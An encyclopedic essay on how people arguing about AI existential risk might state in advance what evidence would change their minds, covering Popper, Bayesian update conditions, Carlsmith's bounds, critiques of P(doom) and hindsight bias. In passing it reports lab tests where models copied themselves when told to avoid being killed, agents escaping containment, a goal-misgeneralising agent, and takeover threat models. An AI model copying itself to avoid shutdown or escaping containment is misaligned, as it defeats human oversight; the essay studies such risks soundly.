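# Stating in advance what evidence would change one's mind about AI risk

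## What the demand asks for

People who argue about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy or disempower humanity often ask one another to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. The request usually comes with an accusation, because those who expect a catastrophe and those who think one very unlikely each suspect the other side of holding a view that no evidence could change. Twentieth-century philosophers had already made the same request of psychoanalysts and religious believers.

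### The dispute over AI risk

The catastrophe at issue is existential, meaning human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review backed by many governments, traces the disagreement to three matters: what future AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to act against human intentions, and where people will deploy them. An AI risk pessimist is someone who gives an existential catastrophe from AI a substantial probability, whatever their temperament. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, probably the best-known pessimists, say they are neither optimists nor pessimists by disposition in *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that anything like present training methods will produce systems with preferences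 alien to human ones, and that such systems, once more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Many other pessimists are far less certain. They think humanity may well keep control, but that the chance of losing it is still too large to accept.

AI risk optimists give such a catastrophe a low probability but agree on little else. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argued that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, an AI much too capable for people to control, and that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, expect AI that can resist control in some circumstances, but they think engineers will make it safe much as they did cars and planes, by releasing versions, watching for faults and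 correcting them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see AI as a transformative technology whose capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they think the slower pace of human and organisational change limits how fast it can transform society. Some people fit neither label comfortably. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sided broadly with the sceptics of imminent superintelligence but conceded that none of their arguments is conclusive. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorted public talk about AI into four narratives (hype, doom, denial and normalcy), so dividing it into two sides is a simplification.

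### Credence and falsifiability

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Williams describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave a credence of 2.3% to an AI system reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A system did so in July 2025. The forecast was poor, but the result did not contradict it, because the forecasters had not called the result impossible.

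Estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe differ widely. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. Estimates from larger panels fall in between. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. That survey counted the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years as a catastrophe, and humanity could recover from such an event.

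Falsifiability is a property of claims rather than people, and a claim is falsifiable if it can conflict with some possible observation. In *Science*, the opening chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) traced the idea to Vienna in 1919, where his friends admired the theories of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler because those theories seemed able to explain everything. Popper once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to him to fit Adler's theory. Adler immediately attributed it to inferiority feelings, though he had not seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

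Popper's point was that the new case had tested nothing. He gave the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared commit a crime and the other that he dared attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any human behaviour that either theory ruled out.

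Einstein's theory of gravitation did rule something out. It implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight, so stars close to the sun in the sky should appear shifted slightly away from it. Astronomers can measure this shift by comparing photographs of those stars taken during an eclipse with photographs of the same stars taken at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. The prediction was risky because, as Popper wrote, the theory would have been refuted if the shift had been definitely absent, and everybody before Einstein would have expected it to be absent.

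Popper thought that an unfalsifiable theory could still be meaningful and even true. He believed that Freud and Adler had seen important things, and that a myth might grow into a testable theory. He also thought that people could avoid admitting error even when their theory was testable. On his account, some early Marxist predictions were testable and failed, and Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. In a footnote about psychoanalysis, he wrote that for a theory to gain real support, "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand." The parties must agree which observable situations would mean that the theory is wrong. Antony Flew similarly challenged religious believers to say what would count against their faith.

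The demand now made in arguments about AI differs from Popper's in two ways. It applies to a person rather than a theory, and a person can be stubborn about even a testable claim. It also allows for partial changes of mind, since someone who gives catastrophe a 2% chance hasn't made a flat claim that an observation could refute.

### One event, five statements

An update condition is a possible observation, named in advance, along with how far and in which direction it would move a person's credence. People easily mistake it for several other kinds of statement about the future. The differences are easier to see with an example, such as an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) copying itself to outside servers without being told to.

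*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes autonomous replication among the precursor capabilities worth tracking for loss of control. The example has to exclude tests, because something close to the event has already happened in laboratories. According to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026), Xudong Pan of Fudan University and colleagues tested 32 models, and 11 of them copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". In October, Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) that AI agents outside tests had already broken into systems and out of containment, but that full escape remained hypothetical.

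Suppose an optimist who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 2% is talking to a pessimist. The figures are invented. "Outside servers" means servers the developer does not control, and every statement is about an event that happens outside a test.

| Form | The example written out |
|---|---|
| Update condition | "If an AI agent copies itself to outside servers without being told to before 2029, I will raise my credence in an existential catastrophe from 2% to 5%." |
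| Prediction | "There is a 25% chance that an AI agent will copy itself to outside servers without being told to before 2029." |
| Bet | "If an AI agent copies itself to outside servers without being told to before 2029, I pay you $200. If none does, you pay me $100." |
| Action trigger | "If an AI agent copies itself to outside servers without being told to before 2029, I will campaign for a pause in AI development." |
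| Crux | "Will an AI agent copy itself to outside servers without being told to before 2029? The answer would move at least one of us on whether catastrophe is likely." |

A prediction concerns only whether an event will happen. An optimist and a pessimist might both put its probability at 25% and still disagree completely about what it would mean. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, reported a warning from the AI company Anthropic that self-replicating AI is coming soon, and judged the threat less novel than it seems. Someone who shares that judgement could confidently predict self-replicating AI and regard it as one more computer-security problem, while someone who thinks it very unlikely could be badly shaken if it came.

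The bet adds money to the prediction, which gives the optimist a reason to be careful about the odds. At a credence of 25%, the optimist expects to come out ahead on the terms in the table. But an optimist who loses owes only the $200 and can still give catastrophe a 2% chance, because the bet was not about catastrophe.

The confusion does more harm with an action trigger, because a promise to act can sound like a promise to reconsider. People's actions depend on how much is at stake as well as on how probable they think it is. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that even a 50% chance of superintelligence killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. Someone who agrees could change their mind greatly, lowering their credence from 90% to 50% in response to evidence, and still ask governments for the same measures. Conversely, a company might halt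 a project after a copying incident because of its lawyers, even if nobody there thinks catastrophe is any likelier than before. The two sides also have no ready-made threshold for action to adopt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as difficult to assess at what point AI models would be likely enough to undermine control to warrant mandatory mitigation.

Of the four, a crux is closest to an update condition. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, did much to popularise the term in these circles. CFAR uses it to mean a belief that another belief depends on, so that a person who lost the first would give up the second as well. One of its examples is a dispute over school uniforms. If a supporter favours uniforms because they soften class distinctions, and would drop the policy on learning that they do not, that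 effect is a crux for the supporter. If the opponent would also change sides on learning that uniforms do soften class distinctions, the two have found a "double crux".

In arguments about AI, a looser definition is needed, where a crux is any question whose answer would change at least one side's view. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants to find forecasting questions that would resolve by 2030 and would, in expectation, change their beliefs the most. Such a crux gives both sides a question to investigate but doesn't specify who would change their mind or by how much. A yes-or-no crux between two people can therefore yield up to four update conditions, one for each person's response to each answer.

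### Three strengths of the norm

Those who want people to state in advance what evidence would change their minds are proposing a norm for arguing about AI risk. They propose different versions of it, and a person can meet an easy version while falling well short of a hard one.

A person can meet the weak form of the norm by saying which kinds of evidence would change their view, and in which direction. It is enough to say, "Signs that AI systems are escaping human control would make me more worried." CFAR suggests a similar sentence in its instructions for finding a double crux: "It would take A, B, or C to make me stop believing X". Such a statement can be sincere and informative, but the speaker can still decide later what counts as A.

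The middle form requires named observations with deadlines, made public. The optimist might post: "If, before 1 January 2029, a developer or an independent evaluator confirms that an AI agent copied itself to servers outside its developer's control, with no instruction to do so and outside any test, I will think an existential catastrophe more likely. If nobody confirms such a case by then, I will think it less likely." The result can depend on details that the weak form leaves out. Pan's models, for example, had prompts about preventing their own deaths. To satisfy the middle form, the optimist has to say in advance whether it would count as copying without instruction if an ordinary customer typed the same words to an agent at work and it copied itself to a rented server.

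The strong form requires numbers and a binding promise to move by that much. The optimist promises to go from 2% to 5% if the event happens and to 1% if it does not. The promise includes a downward move because, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out, people who reason consistently should not be able to foresee which way their own credence will go. Rosenberg and colleagues' search for cruxes depended on estimates of this kind, since nobody can rank questions by expected change of belief without some figure for the change. A binding promise goes further than an estimate, because the optimist can no longer look at the event when it comes, decide that it means less than it seemed to, and stay at 2%.

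Only the strong form requires an update condition with all its parts. The weak form requires a direction, and the middle form adds an observation and a date, but neither requires people to say how far they would move. In his footnote, Popper asked for more than the weak form does, because he wanted particular observable situations agreed on beforehand. But he set no deadline, and he had in mind the refutation of a theory rather than a shift of three percentage points.

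Advocates of the norm expect it to expose empty claims. A person who cannot name any observation that would count against a view may discover, or show everyone else, that the view has no bearing on anything observable. Barnett and colleagues make this kind of complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, whose theory, they write, "only ever explains data after the fact". Advocates also expect the norm to prevent excuses. Once the optimist has published the sentence about outside servers, it is harder to say after an incident that copying was never the important thing. A pessimist who has published a condition likewise finds it harder to make excuses if the deadline passes without incident.

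Finally, advocates of the norm hope it will help people outside the argument tell who reasons well. Legislators and newspaper readers can seldom judge a technical dispute about how training shapes an AI system's goals, but they can compare what someone wrote in 2026 with what happened by 2029 and with what that person says then.

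## Update conditions as conditional probabilities

The optimist who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 2% has promised to go to 5% if an AI agent copies itself to outside servers before 2029, and to 1% if none does. These two revised estimates are consistent with the current 2% only if the optimist puts the chance of such an incident by then at 25%.

### The three numbers

Let H be the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and let E be the observation named in the condition, here the copying incident. P(H) is the optimist's current credence in H. P(H given E) is a conditional probability, the optimist's credence in H supposing E happens. It equals P(H and E) divided by P(E).

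Bayes' rule describes how an observation should move a credence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on H are P(H) divided by P(not-H), so a credence of 2% means odds of 2 to 98. The rule is:

Odds on H after seeing E = odds on H before × [P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not-H)]

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the observation is if the claim is true as if it is false. A copying incident would raise the optimist's odds from 2:98 to 5:95, or by a factor of about 2.6, so the optimist must think such an incident is about 2.6 times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If the deadline passes without one, the odds fall to 1:99, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.5.

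Two people can agree on a likelihood ratio and still change their probabilities by very different amounts. A pessimist at 50% who accepted the figure of 2.6 would rise 22 points to 72% after the incident, while the optimist would rise only 3 points. Someone who heard only the size of each change might think that the pessimist had overreacted or that the optimist was being stubborn, though both treated the evidence the same way.

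A full update condition has three numbers: P(E), P(H given E) and P(H given not-E). Nobody who has chosen them is free to choose a present credence as well. Either E happens or it doesn't, so the present credence in H has two parts:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not-E) × P(H given not-E)

For the optimist, this comes to 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. This sum is an average of the two credences the optimist might end up with, weighted by how likely each is. A person's present credence must therefore equal the weighted average of their possible later ones.

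A current credence should equal the average of the credences one would hold after seeing E and after not seeing it, weighted by the probability of each. So if seeing E would raise the credence, not seeing E must lower it. Suppose the optimist, now at 2%, promised to move to 5% after an incident and otherwise stay at 2%. With a 25% chance of an incident, the average would be 2.75%, so the optimist should already be above 2%.

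The fall can be very small, however. An optimist who gave the incident only a 1% chance, and would still go from 2% to 5% if it happened, would drop to about 1.97% if it didn't. People can reasonably leave their estimate almost unchanged when something they never expected fails to happen, but not if they thought it likely and meant to treat it as important evidence.

### Why the direction can be predictable

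In 2023, Carlsmith gave the example of someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart" by their own standard. If it is, they will put the chance of AI doom at 50%, and if it is not, at 10%. Their credence in doom now must be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, which is 42%.

If the model turns out to be scary smart, this person's odds on doom rise from 42:58 to even, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. If it disappoints, the odds fall by a factor of more than six, to 10:90, a likelihood ratio of about 0.15. The reassuring result would be much stronger evidence because the person already expected the frightening one and had mostly allowed for it.

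Carlsmith notes that consistent people can sometimes predict which way their credence will move, even though the averaging rule requires the expected change to be zero. The person in his example is 80% sure of becoming more worried. The probable change is a rise of 8 points, and the improbable one is a fall of 32. Since 0.8 × 8 equals 0.2 × 32, the expected change is zero.

People can even expect to become more confident in a claim they think is false. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. Someone in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so they expect to live but put their chance of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile downstream will tell them so. They are therefore 80% sure that in a mile they will have seen no sign and raised their estimate from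 8% to 10%.

Some AI optimists are in the passenger's position. They think very powerful AI will probably arrive, that it will probably be safe, and that good evidence about its safety will come late. They should expect to grow more worried for a while as the technology improves. But the passenger's worry rises only from 8% to 10% at the missing sign, and a jump to 50% would need some other explanation.

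Carlsmith suspects that many people do jump like this, because they haven't really imagined the evidence they say they expect. Suppose that the person in his first example, asked on a quiet afternoon, had said 20% if the model is scary smart and 10% if not, which makes 18% overall. Then the model arrives, it is as clever as they predicted, and they find themselves at 50%. The 20% was not their real conditional credence. In principle it could cost them money. They would have agreed in advance to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, with the sale to go through only if the model is scary smart. They expected the ticket to be worth $20 to them at that point, and it is now worth $50. (Carlsmith sets aside the difficulty of collecting.)

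### A limit on growing more worried

The averaging rule also limits the probability people can give to their credence ever growing by a given factor. Let p be their present credence and q the probability that it ever reaches x × p. Suppose we stop tracking the credence as soon as it reaches that level. The last credence we record is then at least x × p with probability q, and otherwise at least zero, so its average is at least q × x × p. The rule holds over any number of steps, so this average must equal p. Therefore q can't be more than 1/x.

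Someone at 1% should therefore give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. The limit is severe for people with very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad, who reviewed a report by Carlsmith on AI risk, put the chance of the catastrophe it describes at 0.00002%, or one in five million. He multiplied his credences in the six premises of Carlsmith's argument, two of which he thought very unlikely. For example, he gave 0.5% to the premise that power-seeking AI systems would go as far as disempowering all of humanity.

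The table applies the limit to Thorstad's figure and several others. Of the two groups that Rosenberg and colleagues brought together, the 0.12% figure comes from the sceptical group and the 20% figure from the concerned group.

| Credence in catastrophe now | Later credence | Highest consistent chance of ever getting there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002% (Thorstad) | 1% or more | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.12% (sceptical group) | 20% or more | 1 in 167 |
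| 2% (the invented optimist) | 20% or more | 1 in 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% or less | 1 in 100 |
| 20% (concerned group) | 0.12% or less | 4 in 5 |

Carlsmith considers someone who shares Thorstad's estimate of the probability of doom, then sees an impressive new model and begins to feel that doom is perhaps 1% likely. If the model's abilities caused the change, that person should earlier have given a model that capable less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of appearing. That position is hard to defend for anyone who had watched AI improve and expected it to continue.

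He puts the same question to people who are waiting for specific evidence, such as agreement among experts or a paper in *Nature*. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*, he urges them to estimate how likely they are to ever see it and what they would believe if they did. Their answers can limit what they can consistently believe now. A person who thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and would put the risk at 1% after reading it, can't consistently put it below 0.1% today.

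The limit also applies to the probability of survival for someone nearly certain of doom. Someone 99.99% sure of doom gives survival a 0.01% chance, and a fall to 99% would multiply that chance by a hundred. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of such estimates, reports Yudkowsky's credence in doom as roughly 95 to 100%. A person at 95% could allow at most a 10% chance of ever coming down to 50%, and a person at 99% could allow at most 2%.

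The limit is much looser for more moderate pessimists. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% can consistently be up to 80% sure of one day sharing the sceptics' 0.12%. So the limit mainly constrains people with extreme credences, whether high or low.

One can also push this test too far. Carlsmith imagines somebody pestered for the probability that the next American president will be a potato. They answer one in 10^50, and a moment later one in 10^40. Under the limit, they should have given themselves at most a one in ten billion chance of ever raising their estimate that much. Yet nothing astonishing has happened, because they only replaced one made-up number with a better one. When someone's credence grows far more than the limit seemed to allow, they have probably made an error somewhere, but the limit doesn't show whether the old figure or the new one is wrong. Carlsmith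 advises a former sceptic in this position not to keep the new estimate low out of loyalty to the old one.

### A published estimate, corrected

Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in his own work. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the report that Thorstad reviewed, put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He reached it by giving a credence to each of the six premises on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

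- By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand the value of power, and outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power: 65%.
- There will be strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
- It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to use: 40%.
- Some that people put to use will seek power in ways that do great damage, over a trillion dollars' worth: 65%.
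- This will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity: 40%.
- That will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is just over 5%. The catastrophe requires the systems in the first premise, so Carlsmith's credence in it, if such systems existed, was 5% divided by 65%, or about 8%. Fairly soon after publishing the estimate, he noticed that this meant he expected to face machines better than any human at science, strategy and persuasion and still be about 92% sure that humanity would avoid the catastrophe. When he imagined that situation, he expected to be much more frightened. In a note added in May 2022, he raised the estimate to over 10%, which implies a credence of more than 15% once the systems exist if he left the 65% unchanged.

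By his own limit, Carlsmith in 2021 should have given at most a 50% chance to ever doubling his estimate. He later asked whether the evidence since then had been alarming enough to explain the change. He thought it might have been, but that he might also just have been wrong, in which case it was best to say "oops". Either way, he had found a fault in the estimate without waiting for any event, just by asking what he would believe if one happened.

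This method depends on trusting one's future self. Nervous flyers know they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they have no reason to adopt that estimate at home. Carlsmith considers it a judgement call whether to trust one's future self. On AI he does, because his future self will have seen far more of the evidence, and he would defer just as readily if that self were less afraid.

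### Why an ideal reasoner need not announce anything

An exercise like this helps people who haven't worked out what they would believe in various circumstances. An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary reasoner whose credences always obey the laws of probability. It wouldn't need the exercise, because it already has a value of P(H given E) for every possible E. If it learns E and nothing else, it adopts that value as its new credence in H, which philosophers call conditionalizing.

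In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave a well-known defence of planning to conditionalize. They considered every plan a person might make for responding to a coming piece of evidence, and asked how accurate the person should expect their beliefs to be under each plan, given their present credences. By any of a wide class of reasonable measures, the plan to conditionalize has the highest expected accuracy, so a person who makes a different plan should expect to end up with less accurate beliefs.

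Bas van Fraassen's 1984 reflection principle connects present and future credences more directly. According to the principle, the optimist's current credence, conditional on having a credence of 5% next year, should be 5%. The averaging rule follows from this. Philosophers usually restrict the principle to people who expect to keep learning and reasoning well, which excludes the nervous flyers.

So publishing an update condition does not improve an ideal Bayesian's own beliefs. If the optimist were an ideal Bayesian, the sentence about outside servers would only describe credences the optimist already had, and the incident would move the optimist to 5% whether or not anyone had heard the sentence.

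A binding promise could even do slight harm. The 5% is an average over all the ways an agent might copy itself, from a clumsy backup attempt to a careful escape, and an ideal reasoner who learned which one had happened would use the probability for that case instead. So if stating conditions in advance improves anyone's beliefs, it must be because real people are not ideal reasoners, or because other people learn something from the statement.

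### Whether the numbers mean anything

These calculations require credences, and some critics, including Thorstad, doubt that a credence in AI catastrophe is a meaningful number. According to Carlsmith, Thorstad came to think his own estimate of 0.00002% was "too generous", but he also wasn't convinced that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense at present. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticizes the argument for catastrophe at length without giving a probability.

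Narayanan and Kapoor make the most detailed case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Another is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and government. The third is personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. After reviewing the same argument in Carlsmith's report, Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002% and Soares put it above 77%.

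Forecasters can sometimes cite their record as a reason to trust them, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this fails for very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster can overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet reliably showing that the other forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

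They object to using these figures to justify costly public policies. They don't object to them as an academic exercise, and they largely accept that unique events can have probabilities in principle. Cosmos Institute's essay goes further and treats "P(doom)", the popular name for a person's credence in AI catastrophe, as unfalsifiable, because an estimate of 30% is consistent with both catastrophe and its absence. The LessWrong essay *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, whose writer generally favours quantifying uncertainty, also argues that a P(doom) of 15% differs in structure from the probability that a bridge will collapse.

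People who defend the numbers tend to claim less for them than critics suppose. Carlsmith called his 5% "highly-unstable". *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the instructions for his reviewers, asked only for a loose sense of where each person stood, on the grounds that even a rough probability is better than a word like "plausible". That seems right, because two people can both call a catastrophe plausible when one means 1% and the other 40%, and they may not find out for years. But a figure that shows roughly where someone stands may still be far too imprecise to support a promise to move from 2% to 5% and not to 4%.

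The objection applies mainly to two of the three numbers in an update condition, P(H given E) and P(H given not-E), because no outcome within the deadline can show that 5% was too high or 1% too low. The third number, P(E), is the chance of the copying incident. It is an ordinary forecast whose outcome will be known by 2029, and a person who makes many such forecasts builds a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasting AI milestones, provided that the wording is clear and the milestone matters. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. The forecasters' combined answer was 96%, but the question defined intelligence by exam performance, so Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast and thought it meant little for policy.

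If the critics are right, the strong form of the norm fails, since it binds people to figures that have no basis. The limit on growing more worried fails too, because no one can check whether a person has multiplied a credence that was never definite. The middle form survives almost entirely, because people can say which way an observation would move their view without giving a probability of catastrophe. They only need to judge that the observation is more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Whatever the numbers are, anyone who judges this must also accept that the absence of the observation is less likely if catastrophe is coming, and so is at least slight evidence against catastrophe.

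The critics make comparative judgements of this kind themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor write that policies restricting AI development are likely to increase existential risk. They predict which way the probability would move without saying what it is.

They also think little evidence could change anyone's beliefs about AI catastrophe one way or the other. If they are right, every likelihood ratio is close to one and no update conditions are worth stating, which would undermine the norm more than any doubt about numbers would. But this is a claim about how people would respond to particular observations, and researchers can test it by asking people, as Rosenberg and colleagues did.

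People who reject P(doom) can also attach conditions to the premises of the argument instead of its conclusion. Cosmos Institute recommends something similar, which is to make conjectures that can fail, such as that models above some level of capability will resist correction. Thorstad's paper shows how a sceptic might do this. He discusses an AI agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, when keys were plentiful, collected them and ignored the chests. Pessimists cite such cases as evidence that training can instil the wrong goal. Thorstad replies that many of them involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of failure the argument for catastrophe needs. He expects the range of such errors to narrow as systems become more capable and meet more varied surroundings. If that is his reason, then his reply should be weaker if a highly capable system, trained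 on a wide range of material, pursued a wrong goal and did great harm to people. He could agree to that, and say what would count as great harm, without estimating the probability of catastrophe.

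## Why it might matter that the condition comes first

An ideal Bayesian would judge a copying incident in the same way before and after it happened. People who want conditions stated in advance doubt that anyone else can. Their argument has four steps:

1. Someone has to judge how strongly an observation bears on a claim about AI, because nobody can look the answer up.
2. Knowing what happened biases that judgement.
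3. A judgement written down beforehand is free of that bias.
4. So the earlier record is better evidence of what the person's theory implied.

The third step is nearly true by definition, although an early judgement can have other faults, such as ignorance or bravado. The second step is a psychological claim that experiments can test.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) reports the classic experiments. He gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes for each. One group read only the description. He told four other groups that one of the outcomes had happened, a different one for each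 group. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the facts in the description.

Students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons across Fischhoff's experiments, people gave an outcome a higher average probability if they believed it had happened. The mean difference was 10.8 percentage points.

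He also asked students to rate how relevant each fact had been to the outcome, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students rated its relevance at 5.8 if they believed the British had won and 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had won. This result bears more directly on AI than the probabilities do, because people arguing about what a copying incident means are also judging relevance.

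Some of this could be sensible learning. As Fischhoff noted, someone who hears that the Gurkhas won may have learned something about wars of that kind. But when he told students in a second experiment to answer as if they had not known the outcome, the difference fell only to 9.2 points. In another study, he and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events just before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When asked later to recall their estimates, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened.

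Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, which is roughly equivalent. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) reported a difference of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) reported no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and its pooled estimate was only 0.12. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists another failed attempt.

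People may also be able to set an outcome aside once it is no longer in front of them. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, showed 90 people short scenarios. When a scenario included the outcome and people were told to ignore it, they gave that outcome a 59% chance on average. When they then saw the same scenario without the outcome, they gave it 49%, almost exactly what people gave before learning it. Two weeks later, their estimates followed whichever answer they had given last. So what people say in the first days after an incident may matter, because they may go on believing it.

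The bias is probably real, then, but modest on average and easier to produce in some settings than in others. Even a modest bias could weaken an update by making the evidence seem to have been coming anyway. By the optimist's numbers, a copying incident has a 62.5% chance of happening by the deadline if catastrophe is coming, and a 24% chance if it is not. Fischhoff calculated that telling people an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. If hindsight doubled both of the optimist's odds, the chances would become 77% and 39%. The likelihood ratio would fall from 2.6 to 2, and the optimist's estimate of catastrophe would rise to just under 4% instead of 5%.

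A pessimist could make the same mistake when a feared incident doesn't happen, and decide that a quiet few years were always likely. Both could be sincere. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review, warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though reconstructing how things looked beforehand might help. A written condition gives people a record to work from.

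### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long debated the related question of whether evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone fitted the theory to evidence already in hand (accommodation). Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that dates alone don't settle whether a theory predicted the evidence or accommodated it. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but philosophers often say that he predicted it, because he seems not to have used it in building his theory. Dates still help, because nobody can fit a theory to an event that hasn't happened yet.

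Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, gave an example in which prediction seems to matter a great deal. Someone tosses an ordinary-looking coin 99 times while a subject writes down the results, which look random. The experimenter then asks the subject to name the first 100 tosses, and the subject reads back the 99 and adds that the next will be heads. In a second case, a different subject lists all 100 tosses before the first one. The first 99 tosses match the list, and the list has heads for the last.

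Both subjects assert the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses support it. Yet the people Maher asked gave heads on the hundredth toss about an even chance when the subject had been told the earlier results, and a probability near one when the subject had predicted them. Maher explains that the successful predictions are evidence of a reliable method. A guesser would get 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10^29 attempts, so the predictor almost certainly has some way of knowing how the coin will land. Reading back a list requires no such method. The advantage disappears if we already know how reliable the method is. For example, if we knew that the predictor was guessing, heads on the hundredth toss would again have an even chance.

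Maher thought chemists had reasoned in this way about Dmitri Mendeleev. In 1871 Mendeleev arranged the 62 known elements in a table, found gaps in the pattern, and described three undiscovered elements that would fill them. Chemists were sceptical at first, but after two of the three were discovered, they became much more confident that the third existed, though the number of known elements had risen only from 62 to 64. Maher concluded that the successful predictions had impressed them, since two more elements added little to the evidence for the pattern.

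The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes Peter Lipton's view that prediction is valuable because scientists may fudge a theory to fit facts they already know. Chemists once believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. After they found that some things gain weight when they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. This fitted the new fact but clashed with everything else people believed about substances. A perfect judge would see the flaw without needing to know why anyone had added the idea. But scientists can misjudge how well their own repairs fit, so Lipton thought it useful to know when they had made one.

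Roger White compares a theorist aiming at the truth to an archer, whose aim may be good or bad. If a theory fits facts it was not designed to fit, that is some evidence that the theorist's aim is good. If the theorist designed it to fit them, the design already explains the fit, and we learn nothing about the theorist's aim.

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, based their argument on overfitting, a problem in statistics. Measurements contain random errors, and a curve with enough bends can pass through every point on a graph. Such a curve follows the errors as well as the real pattern, so it will predict new points badly. They imagined two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds a theory from some of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie looks at all of it before building hers. Unlike Annie's close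 fit, Penny's success is evidence that she has not overfitted.

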